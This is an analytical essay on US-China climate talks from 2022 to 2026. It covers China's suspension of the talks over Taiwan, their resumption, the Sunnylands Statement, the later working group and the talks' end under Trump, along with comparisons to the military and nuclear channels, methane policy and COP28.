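The two governments also finally decided to "operationalize" the climate working group. The envoys would lead it together, with officials from the relevant ministries. Its subjects included the energy transition, methane, the reuse of materials, deforestation, and low-carbon cities, states and provinces. It would run joint projects and assess how far both sides had carried out this statement and the two from 2021. Smaller items in the statement included a revived forum on energy efficiency, an event for states, provinces and cities in the first half of 2024, and support for a binding treaty on plastic pollution.

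Coal was the biggest omission. American officials were worried that China had permitted 106 gigawatts of new coal capacity, roughly two power plants a week, and Kerry had named a phase-down of Chinese coal as one of the main US goals. The statement sets no limit on new plants and no date for closing old ones. It mentions coal only among the fuels that renewables should replace and the subjects on which COP28 should "send signals". The two countries reaffirmed the Glasgow declaration, so China's earlier promise to phase down coal consumption in 2026–2030 still stood, but China added nothing to it. The Sunnylands estate says the statement "committed" both countries to a faster reduction of coal, oil and gas generation, but that is too strong because the passage uses the words "intend" and "anticipate".

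*The new U.S.-China climate statement*, by Hultman, Cui and colleagues, found "substantial new areas of commitment". This is fair for methane and the 2035 targets but generous for power generation. Kerry and Xie also included no provision in the Sunnylands statement for keeping the talks going if another dispute broke out, so China could suspend them as easily as it had in August 2022.

### When each of the eight channels returned

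The table compares the eight countermeasures of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs with what the two governments later announced. The date given for the military meetings is the day the presidents agreed to hold them, before any had taken place. The main sources for that day are the American account, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), reproduced by the American Presidency Project, and the Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

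| No. | Channel | How it returned | Date | Months from 5 August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theater Commanders Talk | Presidents agreed to resume calls | 15 November 2023 | 15.3 |
| 2 | Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Presidents agreed to resume | 15 November 2023 | 15.3 |
| 3 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Presidents agreed to resume | 15 November 2023 | 15.3 |
| 4 | Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Neither government mentioned it at Woodside | None announced there | – |
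| 5 | Legal assistance in criminal matters | Xi called for judicial and law enforcement cooperation, without a specific agreement | None announced there | – |
| 6 | Action against transnational crimes | Only drug trafficking, through the counternarcotics agreement | 15 November 2023, in part | 15.3, in part |
| 7 | Counternarcotics | Presidents welcomed its resumption and set up a working group | 15 November 2023 | 15.3 |
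| 8 | Talks on climate change | Kerry confirmed formal talks at COP27 | 16 November 2022 | 3.4 |

Climate talks thus resumed a full year before any other channel for which the two governments announced a date. The military and counternarcotics channels seem to have lasted, since Biden and Xi reviewed progress on both when they met in November 2024, according to a readout from the American Presidency Project.

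The climate talks were formally suspended for less than four months, but took another year to produce anything. The envoys first met again in the week of 6 November 2022, three months after the suspension, and formal talks resumed on 16 November. Both envoys had confirmed the formal talks by 19 November. CSIS dates the "official restart" to Kerry's trip to Beijing in July 2023, more than 11 months after the suspension. That date is defensible because nothing visible had happened since COP27, but the envoys' confirmation is better evidence than the lack of results. The first joint output was the Sunnylands Statement, 15.3 months after the suspension and exactly a year after Bali.

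### Why the talks came back

The timing suggests that the leaders decided to resume the talks. On 9 November 2022 Kerry could only talk informally, but a week later he was in formal talks. The most obvious change in between was the Bali meeting. Kerry had said in October that a decision to resume rested with Xi, and events supported his view. At Woodside, the presidents also restored three military channels and the counternarcotics work in a single afternoon. But the months after Bali showed that an agreement between leaders was not enough to keep the talks moving. The leaders' role also doesn't explain why Xi wanted better relations in the first place.

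The UN calendar strongly influenced the timing of the talks, because summit deadlines gave negotiators a reason to finish once their leaders had allowed them to negotiate. At Bali, China tied its promise of joint climate work to COP27. In July 2023 the two sides planned their next meetings around COP28, and the Sunnylands Statement came out 16 days before that summit opened. Its last four points were about COP28. But China had suspended the talks in August 2022 even though COP27 was only three months away. Calls between military commanders also resumed at almost the same time as the Sunnylands Statement, though they had no UN deadline.

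Kerry and Xie's rapport probably mattered most in the long gaps between summits. They had met more than 50 times since early 2021 and kept in touch through the freeze, so they did not have to rebuild a relationship in November 2022. Both were also close to leaving, which may have made them keener to finish. Kerry would turn 80 during COP28, and Beijing was preparing to replace Xie with the diplomat Liu Zhenmin. But their friendship was not enough to prevent or end the suspension. Wang and Bland credit institutional frameworks as well as individuals, but the main institution here, the working group, had never operated. Kerry and Xie still had the two statements they had signed in 2021, and they took most of the group's agenda from those.

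The effect of economic pressure on China is harder to assess. CSIS noted China's slow recovery in the summer of 2023, and at Woodside Xi complained about American export controls, investment screening and sanctions. These worries gave China's leaders good reason to want a calmer relationship and a successful summit. But Biden gave Xi no relief, and said the United States would keep acting to stop advanced American technology from being used against the United States. The weak economy also made China less willing to move on climate, because a faster exit from coal could, in CSIS's view, threaten growth and energy security. My guess is that the economy helped bring Xi to California and, if anything, weakened the climate text.

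The direct testimony that Track II helped concerns the military channels. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. She told NPR, in an interview carried in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, that after China cut off military talks, American officials "floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about what renewed military communication could look like, at what level it should take place and which topics it should cover. The officials then took the results into formal channels and negotiated the resumption there. Her account is first-hand, though she gave it three years later as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track II meetings itself. By her account, the unofficial meetings had a useful but limited role in working out terms that governments could then negotiate. Climate experts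 were also meeting unofficially in 2022, but there is no comparable account of an official using those meetings to restart the climate talks, and there was less need to do so because Kerry and Xie were already in contact.

### Did Washington concede anything on Taiwan?

The public record contains little evidence for another possible explanation, that Beijing resumed the talks because it gained a concession on Taiwan. In the Chinese account of the Bali meeting, Xi called Taiwan "the first red line" in the relationship, and Biden said that the United States did not support "Taiwan independence", "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan". The White House left those assurances out of its account and reported that Biden had said the one-China policy was unchanged and had objected to China's "coercive and increasingly aggressive actions" towards the island. Even if the Chinese account is entirely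 accurate, the central assurance was not new, because Xi remarks in the same account that Biden had given it "on many occasions".

At Woodside, Xi went further and asked the United States to stop arming Taiwan and to support China's "peaceful reunification" with it. In his summary for the press, Wang Yi also urged Washington to "oppose" Taiwan independence, a stronger word than "not support". Biden agreed to none of this. Even in the Chinese account, he repeated only that the United States "does not support" independence, and in the American account he called for restraint in China's military activity around the strait. Good Morning America reported that there was no progress on Taiwan and that the two sides "reiterated old talking points".

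Beijing may have valued the repetition. Xi said at Woodside that China took the American statements in Bali seriously, and hearing them again from the president could have made it easier for Beijing to justify renewed cooperation to its domestic audience. Washington may also have made a private promise, but Tsai's and Lai's transits through the United States in 2023 make it unlikely that it had agreed to stop them.

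## Did later disputes over Taiwan stop the talks again, and what ended them?

### Podesta and Liu take over

Kerry and Xie launched the climate working group by video on 12 January 2024, more than two years after promising it at Glasgow. The group extended the channel well beyond the two envoys' offices for the first time. Its subcommittee heads included the US deputy energy secretary, a senior official of the US Environmental Protection Agency and three Chinese officials at about vice-minister level (Li 2024, *Work group with US eyes climate plan*). The same day, China's environment ministry announced that Xie, then 74, was stepping down because of his health. His successor, Liu Zhenmin, had been a vice-minister of foreign affairs and a UN under-secretary-general. Kerry left soon afterwards, and John Podesta, Biden's senior adviser on international climate policy, replaced him.

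Podesta and Liu first met in their new roles in Washington on 8–9 May. Yao Zhe, an adviser at Greenpeace East Asia, described them as meeting on "a narrow spit of common ground" that their predecessors had carved out. The joint summary, reproduced in Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*, supports her description. The agenda came from the Sunnylands Statement, and much of the text restates what each country already intended to do. The newer items were practical steps: training people to measure and cut methane, extending that technical work to industrial nitrous oxide, and holding a summit on methane and similar gases at COP29, the UN conference in Baku that November.

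The group met again in Beijing on 4–6 September. According to the American summary, distributed by Public (2024), specialists had by then discussed subjects from the Sunnylands Statement in four smaller groups. The envoys discussed how each country was preparing its 2035 target, and both ambassadors joined a forum and a round table alongside the meeting. Neither meeting produced a new emissions target, but the specialists were now comparing methods regularly, as the group's supporters had wanted in 2022.

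### The Taiwan events of 2024

The working group started in a tense year for Taiwan. The day after its launch, Taiwan's voters elected Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing calls a separatist, as president. The table lists the climate meetings alongside the main Taiwan events. Its figures for American arms come from Liang (2024), *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*.

| Date in 2024 | Climate channel | Taiwan |
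|---|---|---|
| 12–13 January | Working group launched by video | Lai elected |
| February | – | US approves $75 million of military electronics |
| April | – | Biden signs a law with $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan |
| 8–9 May | Working group meets in Washington | – |
| 20–24 May | – | Lai inaugurated; China holds two days of exercises around the island |
| 29–30 May | Date set for an event in Berkeley for states, provinces and cities | – |
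| June | – | US approves $300 million of F-16 parts, then $360 million of drones and loitering munitions |
| 17 July | – | China announces that it is holding off arms control talks, citing arms sales |
| 4–6 September | Working group meets in Beijing | – |
| 14 October | – | China holds a one-day exercise around the island |

It is fairly safe to conclude that disputes over Taiwan did not interrupt the climate talks in 2024. The governments' summaries of the May and September meetings mention no cancelled or delayed climate meeting. The summaries may be incomplete, because governments seldom announce that a technical call was postponed, and China can refuse to meet for months without saying so publicly, as it did with arms control that year. But American officials soon complained in public about the arms control refusal, and they would have had the same reason to complain if Beijing had stopped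 the climate talks. Liu also hosted Podesta in Beijing less than four months after the May exercises and seven weeks after China publicly linked arms control to Taiwan.

These events don't show that the channel could now withstand a crisis. In 2022 China was protesting a visit by an American leader, whereas neither the inauguration in Taipei nor China's own exercises were American acts. The October exercise also came after both of the year's regular working group meetings, so Beijing had little left to cancel that year except the summit in Baku. The arms sales were American acts, and Wang and Bland cite the two envoys' visits as a sign that formal structures can keep people talking despite political tension. They may be right, but Beijing had another target for its anger about the arms sales.

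### July 2024: China holds off nuclear talks

Only one round of the targeted talks had taken place. On 6 November 2023, while Kerry and Xie were at Sunnylands, Sun Xiaobo of China's foreign ministry and Mallory Stewart of the US State Department met in Washington to discuss arms control and non-proliferation (stopping the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* dates the previous meeting of this kind to 2018. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists the subjects as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, export controls, the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, security in outer space and conventional arms control.

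The Americans proposed that the two sides notify each other before launching missiles, set up a crisis hotline, and find ways to avoid clashes in space. China gave no substantive answer. Stewart, quoted in Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*, admitted the following February that there had not been "much substantive progress", though she thought it unrealistic to expect any from a first meeting after so long.

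On 17 July 2024, a reporter from China News Service, a state news agency, asked China's foreign ministry about American complaints that China was refusing a second round of talks. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said continued arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", so China had decided to "hold off" discussing another round (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024)). He blamed Washington entirely. The State Department said the decision "undermines strategic stability" and makes an arms race more likely.

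The order of events makes Lin's explanation look incomplete. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under-secretary for arms control, told a Senate committee on 15 May that China had refused a second meeting, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). By then Washington had approved two arms packages worth $375 million in total since the November talks, and Congress had appropriated the financing. But nearly two-thirds, by value, of the arms Washington approved between those talks and July came in June, after the refusal. The June sales may explain why Beijing publicly linked its refusal to Taiwan, but they cannot explain the refusal itself.

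Kulacki (2024), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, offers a broader explanation in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*. He thinks both delegations left the November meeting disappointed. The Americans had hoped to learn more about China's nuclear plans, and the Chinese had hoped for some sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". He also points to an unofficial (Track II) meeting in Shanghai four months later, where Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese side. One veteran Chinese participant said afterwards that he had "lost heart". Kulacki believes that the participants' pessimism reached senior officials and contributed to China's decision to suspend the talks. He has no direct evidence of this, but the timing fits. If he is right, unofficial meetings do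 not always help official ones.

China also had less to lose than in the climate talks. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 operational warheads and would have 1,000 by 2030, and Beijing had traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their much larger arsenals before it would negotiate about its own. The arms control talks had produced no joint statement or standing group, and mainly offered Washington a view of a build-up that Beijing preferred to keep private. The climate channel had given China three joint statements, a visible role in the UN process and technical work on problems it was already tackling at home. Nuclear weapons also bear much more directly on the Taiwan dispute than methane does, because both governments have to plan for a war over the island. An arms sale could plausibly damage arms control talks, and Beijing could stop those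 talks without seeming to punish the rest of the world.

Beijing was selective even about which security talks it stopped. In July 2024 it did not stop the talks on military safety at sea that it had restarted in April. It had also held a first round of official talks on AI with the United States in Geneva that May.

### Have the nuclear talks resumed?

The 2023 consultations have not resumed in their original form. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives November 2023 as the date of the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control. During 2026, however, officials from the two countries met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral meetings to discuss an American allegation that China carried out a small nuclear test in June 2020. Representatives of all five recognised nuclear powers, including both countries, also consulted in New York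 in the week of 5 October, but none of them has published what was said (Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026)). CNN reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it.

On 19 November 2026, Xi, Trump and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen and announced a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement sets out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing risks, so it is too early to count the dialogue as a replacement. Liang noticed that Xi left out the usual demand that America and Russia make deep cuts first, which may matter more than the announcement.

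All of this happened after Washington announced its largest ever arms package for Taiwan, about ten times the value of the four packages it approved between December 2023 and June 2024. Beijing still became somewhat more willing to discuss nuclear weapons, which suggests that arms sales were not the main obstacle.

### How Washington closed the climate channel

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. A week later the United States formally notified the UN that it was leaving the Paris Agreement for the second time. Withdrawal takes a year under the agreement's rules, and the UN's notice to the other members, *United States of America* (2025), gives 27 January 2026 as the effective date.

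The administration stopped taking part before that date. In the first months of the term, American officials skipped at least four UN climate meetings, and the government cancelled $4 billion pledged to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, according to The Daily Climate's *U.S. officials skip global climate meetings, raising concerns about engagement*. The United States sent no delegation to COP30 in Brazil that November, according to Scientific American.

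In January 2026 Trump went further than he had in his first term, signing a memorandum that ordered the country out of 66 international bodies and treaties. These included the Framework Convention itself and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments (WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026)). United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the notification of withdrawal from the convention to 27 February 2026 and the withdrawal itself to a year later, though press reports often treat it as already complete. The United States was therefore still a member when it stayed away from COP31 in November 2026.

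The bilateral channel seems to have ended without an announcement like China's in August 2022. Podesta's post ended with the Biden administration, and the working group needed an American to lead it jointly with Liu. *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void* (Mathiesen and Weise, 2025) described the US exit from the Paris Agreement as "reneging on past deals with Beijing". Wang and Bland report that Chinese negotiators had already raised the first American withdrawal as a cautionary tale during Kerry's visits in 2021 and 2023.

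China kept negotiating with others. In June 2026 its environment minister, Huang Runqiu, co-hosted a climate meeting in Brussels with the European Union and Canada, where he said the UN process would not slow down "because of the absence of individual countries" (AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says*). China sent Vice President Han Zheng and several ministers to COP31. During the conference, Xi, Trump and Putin agreed to increase production and supply of petroleum products, citing disruption from the war in Iran. When reporters asked about the oil agreement, Chris Bowen, the Australian minister leading the COP31 negotiations, defended China's part in them (ABC Color's *Presidencia de COP31 defiende rol constructivo de China*, 2026).

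### Was it really American politics?

The strongest evidence that Taiwan did not end the climate talks is that the rest of the relationship recovered without them. By late 2026 the two presidents were meeting, their militaries were talking, and the governments had opened a new series of AI talks. If Taiwan, or bad relations in general, had ended the climate talks, they should have resumed too, as they did after Bali. Instead, the United States remained absent. The climate talks have also now lapsed twice for years at a time, both times after Trump won an election.

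Rivalry over clean technology explains why the talks were modest better than it explains why they stopped. *Protecting the Global Climate Agenda in an Era of China-US Competition*, an opinion article in The Diplomat, gives it more weight, blaming tariffs, export restrictions and competition over solar panels, batteries and minerals, along with the American withdrawals, for weakening the cooperation. This rivalry surely limited what Podesta and Liu could agree, but the working group met even though the American solar sanctions and export controls were in place before it began.

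The evidence up to 2026 supports the conclusion that disputes over Taiwan interrupted the climate talks and American domestic politics ended them. The working group was no longer meeting by December 2025, when Washington announced its record arms package for Taiwan, so we don't know whether Beijing would have suspended the talks in response.

### What continues outside the two governments

Some cooperation never depended on the White House. California signed a climate memorandum with China's main planning agency in 2013, and its governor, Gavin Newsom, secured a further declaration when he met Xi in 2023. *US-China Dialogue Identifies Priority Areas for Climate Cooperation*, from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, describes an unofficial dialogue whose delegates planned to keep meeting after COP29. Academics interviewed in The Politic's *Collaboration in the Face of Competition*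 said joint research was also continuing.

The federal withdrawal did not automatically end these contacts, but it is much less certain how active they were in 2026. Some had relied on official help. The Berkeley event and the Beijing round table for cities and provinces were both attached to the working group, and WRI's delegates had expected to hold some of their meetings in the expert groups set up after Sunnylands. A governor can exchange methods for cutting emissions with a Chinese province, but cannot negotiate a national target.

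### The military channels in November 2026

The military talks that China cancelled in 2022 have outlasted the climate talks that it only suspended. The two sides have met twice a year under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The latest meeting ran from 18 to 20 November 2026 in Shanghai, overlapping with Trump's visit to Shenzhen. Officers reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on topics for 2027 (Global Times, 2026).

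Contact at the level of regional commanders has also returned in some form. General Yang Zhibin, who heads the Chinese command responsible for the Taiwan area, led a delegation to a defence conference in Canada in 2026. The Chinese delegates met separately with American representatives there, though this is not the same as the telephone calls that China cancelled. The state of the third channel, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, is harder to establish, but officials from the two defence departments met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 in a separate working group on crisis communication. UDN's *與川習會同時！中美在上海舉行海上軍事安全會議 商定明年還見* (2026) reports that they discussed adding lines of communication.

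Beijing broke off all military contact over arms sales in 2010, but this time it kept some going. The maritime group met in Hawaii in May 2026, about five months after the record arms package. Beijing may have changed its habits, or it may just have wanted calm while Trump was holding back a second package. The Chinese navy objected to American "freedom of navigation" voyages after the November 2025 round and again after the May meeting. Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* notes that these voyages often pass through the Taiwan Strait.

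## What did the freeze cost?

The freeze prevented meetings between the two governments and may have delayed some of their agreed joint work. There is much less reason to think it raised emissions. There seems to be no published estimate of its effect on emissions, and making one would require guessing what the talks would have achieved had they continued.

### The missing meetings

Liu Yuanling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says in China Dialogue's *Roundtable*, published soon after the suspension, that Xie's and Kerry's teams had met 31 times by video and four times in person in one earlier year. At that pace, they would have met about ten times in the 3.4 months between the suspension and the resumption of formal talks. Byford Tsang of E3G says in Gizmodo's *China Halts Climate Talks With U.S.* that the envoys had also talked regularly in the first half of 2022.

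The working group lost more time. It launched in January 2024, 16 months after its specialists had expected to hold their first meeting. The freeze directly explains only the first few of those months. The balloon dispute and Xie's illness explain much of the rest, though if the specialists had already been meeting by the autumn of 2022, they might have carried on without him.

It is harder to say what these meetings would have produced. Belinda Schäpe of E3G regretted the suspension but told China Dialogue that the two countries had made little progress through bilateral channels since Glasgow. Some researchers worried that the rift would spread to joint academic work. One of them said in the South China Morning Post's *Suspension of China-US climate talks clouds prospects for joint research, academics say* that it was "too early to tell". S&P Global expected work on green hydrogen, carbon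 capture and methane to suffer. The effect on methane work is the easiest to check because the two governments had set dates for it.

### Methane: a plan that came a year late

Methane has around 30 times the warming power of carbon dioxide over a century, and China emits more of it than any other country. *Q&A* (Patel, 2023), an explainer from the climate website Carbon Brief, cites two estimates of China's annual methane emissions, 58 million and 65 million tonnes. About 40 percent escapes from coal mines, and a similar share comes from farming, mainly cattle and rice paddies.

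The U.S. and China had said at Glasgow that, besides China's national plan, both intended to develop further methane controls before COP27, nationally and in their states and provinces. They planned to meet in the first half of 2022 to discuss standards for methane from fossil fuels and waste, and incentives for farmers to emit less.

The deadline for the methane meeting passed a month before Pelosi landed in Taiwan. Climate Home News and China Dialogue both reported on the cancelled September meetings, but neither mentioned an earlier one on methane. If none took place, the two governments were behind schedule before the freeze.

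China then missed the deadline for its national plan. S&P Global reported that it had still not published one in late October 2022. Around the time of COP27, China announced a plan covering oil and gas, agriculture and waste, according to Argus Media's *Cop 27*, but the announcement did not mention coal mining. The full text appeared on 7 November 2023 and did cover coal mines.

Eleven government departments issued China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *China Methane Emissions Control Action Plan* (2023), which sets 20 tasks. Several are about measurement. Coal mines, oil and gas fields, farms, landfills and sewage works are to start reporting their methane regularly, and officials are to check the data by sampling and on-site inspection. The plan also has some numerical targets:

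- Coal companies should be using 6 billion cubic metres of mine gas a year by 2025.
- Farms should be putting more than 80 percent of livestock waste to use by 2025, and more than 85 percent by 2030.
- Cities should be reusing around 60 percent of household waste by 2025.

None of these is a target for cutting emissions. A country can capture more mine gas and still emit more methane if it also digs more coal. For farming, the plan aims to reduce methane per unit of produce, so total emissions could rise with output. Ryan Driskell Tate of Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks coal mines, nevertheless thought the plan was "nothing to sneeze at", according to China Dialogue's *What does China's new methane plan mean for the climate?*

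Experts quoted by Patel give reasons for the missing target that have little to do with the United States. Chen Meian of the Chinese think tank iGDP pointed to poor emissions data and to China's repeatedly missed targets for capturing coalbed methane. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air blamed a lack of political will. He noted that China had stopped publishing its methane emissions in 2014, and believed it did so to avoid drawing attention to a "huge increase".

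The accounts of the plan's timing do not mention the freeze as a cause of delay. *China Releases Methane Emissions Control Action Plan* (2023), by IGSD, an environmental institute that translated the plan, describes an "extensive interagency review" before the State Council, China's cabinet, would approve it. That fits the resistance from the agriculture and energy ministries and the omission of coal from the 2022 announcement. China's ministries would have had to settle those arguments whether or not Kerry and Xie were talking.

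The evidence that the revived talks influenced when China published the plan is better. China released it on the last official day of the Sunnylands meeting. Li Shuo, the Greenpeace adviser who had warned about COP27 and later moved to the Asia Society, called the release "a goodwill gesture" and said there "certainly wouldn't have been further deals" without it. The Sino-German agricultural centre DCZ instead called the plan "strategically timed" for COP28, which opened three weeks later. Both could be right. The freeze may have delayed the plan by some months by removing American help and a reason to hurry, but the ministries' disagreements probably delayed it more.

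Xie disputed that the delay meant inaction. At COP28 he said China had been introducing methane measures since 2007 and that critics had mistaken the lack of a national plan for slow progress (S&P Global, 2023). He was defending his own record, but an observer had predicted in August 2022 that China's "domestic war on methane" would continue without the talks (Volcovici, 2022, *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*).

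### Emissions and policy during the freeze

China's carbon dioxide emissions barely changed in 2022, rising by 1.3 percent on official data or falling by 1 percent on other figures (Myllyvirta, *Contradictory coal data clouds China's CO2 emissions 'rebound' in 2022*, 2023). In 2023, emissions from China's energy sector grew by 5.2 percent (Myllyvirta, *Record drop in China's CO2 emissions needed to meet 2025 target*, 2024). World emissions from fossil fuels and cement reached a record 36.8 billion tonnes that year, and would have stayed roughly flat without China's increase (Carbon Brief, *Growth of Chinese fossil CO2 emissions drives new global record*, 2023).

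The freeze doesn't explain this increase. Myllyvirta attributes the 2023 rise to fast-growing electricity demand, weak rains that reduced hydropower and increased coal use, and a rebound in oil use after China ended its Covid restrictions. In *Energy-intensive economic growth, compounded by unfavourable weather, pushed emissions up*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the hydropower shortage added 115 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and the reopening about 100 million, while milder weather cut about 35 million. Together these temporary factors explain around a third of the year's growth. The agency attributes much of the rest to energy-intensive economic growth.

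The faster growth also began before the freeze. China's emissions rose by an average of 3.8 percent a year in 2021–2023, compared with 0.9 percent in 2016–2020, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 22 February* (2024). Emissions hardly changed in 2022, so they must have risen by roughly 5 percent or more in 2021, about as fast as in 2023. Kerry and Xie signed two joint statements in 2021, the best year for the talks.

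The methane plan gives a rough idea of how much the delay could have mattered. Its target for mine gas is 6 billion cubic metres of methane, which weighs about 4 million tonnes and has the warming effect of about 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If Chinese mines had been capturing none of this gas, and the late plan had postponed all of it by a year, the loss would be about as large as the effect of the 2023 hydropower shortage. The real loss is probably far smaller, because mines were already using some of their gas and the plan still set the deadline at 2025.

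Renewable construction in China sped up while the talks were stalled. Li (2023), in *Three Observations on China at COP28*, calls the growth in 2023 "astronomical". He thought China could triple its wind and solar capacity by 2030 from its 2022 level, but probably not from its 2023 level, because it had built so much in between. More talks might have slowed China's approval of new coal plants a little, but even the Sunnylands Statement set no limit on new plants. By 2024 clean energy had grown enough to keep China's emissions from March to December below their level in the same months of 2023 (Myllyvirta, 2025, *Record surge of clean energy in 2024 halts China's CO2 rise*).

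The most important American climate decision of the period came a week after the suspension. On 12 August 2022 (the date in Earth Commons' *Archive*), the House under Pelosi passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy, and sent it to Biden to sign. Later estimates were that American renewable capacity would grow two- to threefold by 2030 with the law's help. Congress did not need an agreement with Beijing to pass the law, and the rupture did not stop it. Schäpe thought rivalry might even help, as each country tried to outdo the other in clean technology and in aid to poorer countries.

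### Does domestic action matter more than talks?

The record of 2022 and 2023 favours the view, reported in *On China, US and Climate, Action, Not Talk Is Key* (Borenstein and Larson, 2022), that policies already under way might matter more than the missing talks. But the interruption was too short to show much about what talks achieve over a decade. Li agreed in 2022 that each country's domestic action mattered most, but he also believed that earlier exchanges had contributed to China's decisions to aim for carbon neutrality and to stop building coal plants abroad. If he is right, a long freeze would do harm by weakening targets, and the harm would appear in emissions data only years later.

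The freeze may also have made agreements among all countries harder to reach. Li had feared a divisive COP27, but the summit still produced a decision on funding to help poor countries with climate damage. Formal talks between the envoys resumed before the summit ended, so it doesn't clearly show what the UN process can do without such talks.

COP28, held in Dubai from 30 November to 13 December 2023, shows more clearly what the restored talks contributed. The table compares the Sunnylands Statement by Kerry and Xie with the summit's main decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2024).

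| Subject | Sunnylands Statement | COP28 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | Supports the G20 aim of tripling world capacity by 2030 | Calls for tripling world capacity by 2030 |
| Energy efficiency | Revives a US–China forum, with no global target | Calls for doubling the yearly rate of improvement by 2030 |
| Methane and similar gases | COP28 should "send signals" on them | Calls for faster, substantial cuts, especially in methane by 2030 |
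| Next national targets | COP28 should encourage economy-wide targets covering all greenhouse gases | Encourages economy-wide targets covering all greenhouse gases |
| Coal power | Renewables should replace coal faster, with no phase-down | Calls for faster efforts to phase down unabated coal power (plants without carbon capture) |
| Fossil fuels in general | COP28 should "send signals" on coal, oil and gas | Calls for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems |

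The passage on national targets is the strongest sign of influence. Both texts affirm that each country sets its own target, then cite the same article of the Paris Agreement, then encourage the same kind of target in almost the same words. The methane language was also "drawn directly" from the US–China agreement, according to Inside Climate News' *The U.S. May Not Have Won Over Critics in Dubai*. The match on renewables is weaker evidence, because the G20 had already endorsed that goal in September. At COP28, China did not sign the separate pledge by more than 100 governments to triple renewables. Li explains that Beijing distrusts side deals at UN summits and is more comfortable not opposing a goal than supporting it.

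The best-known words in the decision, about a transition away from fossil fuels, came from outside the Sunnylands Statement. Australia and Pacific island states had used similar language in a deal that November, and Australia and Norway brought the term up again when the Dubai talks were close to failing, according to the AFP report *How COP's fossil fuel taboo was finally broken by the Emiratis* (2023). Li points out that the Sunnylands Statement did not address the long-term future of fossil fuels at all.

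Washington and Beijing still had to accept those words. Xie said the two countries had offered "joint proposals to unlock the deadlock" (Xu, 2023, *China, US help break COP28 deadlock*), but he was describing his own work and was not a neutral source. A European negotiator, who had less reason to flatter either side, told AFP that the main American contribution was securing China's backing. Some observers also credited China with using its good relations with oil exporters to help bring them to a deal (S&P Global).

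That cooperation had a downside too. According to AFP, the United States let other countries lead the fight for a "phase-out" of fossil fuels because it did not want to upset its fragile partnership with China. Li's *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement* calls prior agreement between the two countries an "insurance" for the UN conference, which seems about right. Other countries supplied much of the ambition in Dubai, but the Sunnylands talks made it less likely that China or the United States would block the result, as any one of nearly 200 countries could have done. A freeze that lasted until December 2023 would have made that risk considerably greater.

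## Can a shared global problem be kept apart from the Taiwan dispute?

Washington and Beijing had already been arguing for a year and a half over whether climate could be kept separate from their other disputes when China suspended the climate talks. Kerry said it could a week after Biden took office, China's foreign ministry rejected this the next day, and neither side changed its position afterwards.

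### Kerry's standalone issue

Kerry made his case at a press briefing on 27 January 2021, in a transcript from the White House (2021). A reporter had asked how he would bring China to the table when relations were so rocky. Together with what he said over the next two years, his answer amounts to an argument in five steps:

1. Climate change threatens every country, including China and the United States.
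2. No country can stop it alone. Kerry said of the United States, "We could go to zero tomorrow and the problem isn't solved."
3. A country that cuts its emissions protects itself along with everyone else, so it is doing the other side no favour.
4. Where there is no favour, there is nothing to pay for. American complaints about stolen intellectual property or the South China Sea "will never be traded for anything that has to do with climate".
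5. The two governments should therefore "compartmentalize" and deal with climate as "a critical standalone issue".

Some Americans feared that Kerry would give way on other disputes to get a climate deal, and he assured them that nothing would be "siphoned off into one area from another". That promise gave Beijing little reason to agree, since it meant that Washington would keep up its pressure everywhere else and still expect Chinese help on climate. The climate talks had also avoided reports of Uyghur forced labour in China's solar industry, and Kerry's senior adviser, Jonathan Pershing, told Congress that July that "we can separate out" climate and human rights, according to CNN's *The US and China can't get along* (2021).

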